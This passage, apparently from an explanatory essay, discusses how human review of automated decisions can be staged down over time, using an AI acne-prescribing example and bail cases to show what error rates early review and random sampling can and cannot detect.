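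A court still can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so its error rates will be estimates. Randomly assigning cases to reviewers would improve these estimates. Auditors also need to interpret changes in the rates carefully because, as Raghavan explains, an influx of very high-risk people can change a group's false positive rate even if the court applies the same rule.

### Reducing review over time

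Human involvement can also decrease as a system builds a track record. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Humans thus go from approving each prescription to reviewing it afterward, and then to auditing the system. Review starts out strict because nobody yet knows how often the system makes mistakes in practice, not because of an impossibility theorem. The short list is also a form of human control, and it may protect patients more than the reviews do because it always excludes riskier drugs.

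The early stages can reveal common errors but will often miss rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 50, there is an 87% chance that at least one mistake will occur among the first 100 patients. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. If a physician who catches every error finds none in 500 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

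The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin and the physician finds no errors among them, the error rate for that group could still be nearly 6%. Moving to a later stage should therefore depend on results for different patient groups as well as the total number treated.

Weekly samples save physicians' time but leave most patients without a second opinion. Suppose the system treats 1,000 people a week and makes mistakes with 10 of them, and a physician checks 50 of the 1,000 at random. She has about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake that week. Over ten weeks she would almost certainly find some, but her samples would miss, on average, 95 of the 100 patients affected. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and a process for using the findings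 to improve the system.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterward may be acceptable for acne, since a patient whose cream doesn't work can usually try another. But in bail cases, later review can't give people back the time they have already spent in jail. A court that copied this design would have a stronger reason to keep checking detentions before they begin, and could reserve sampling for decisions to release.
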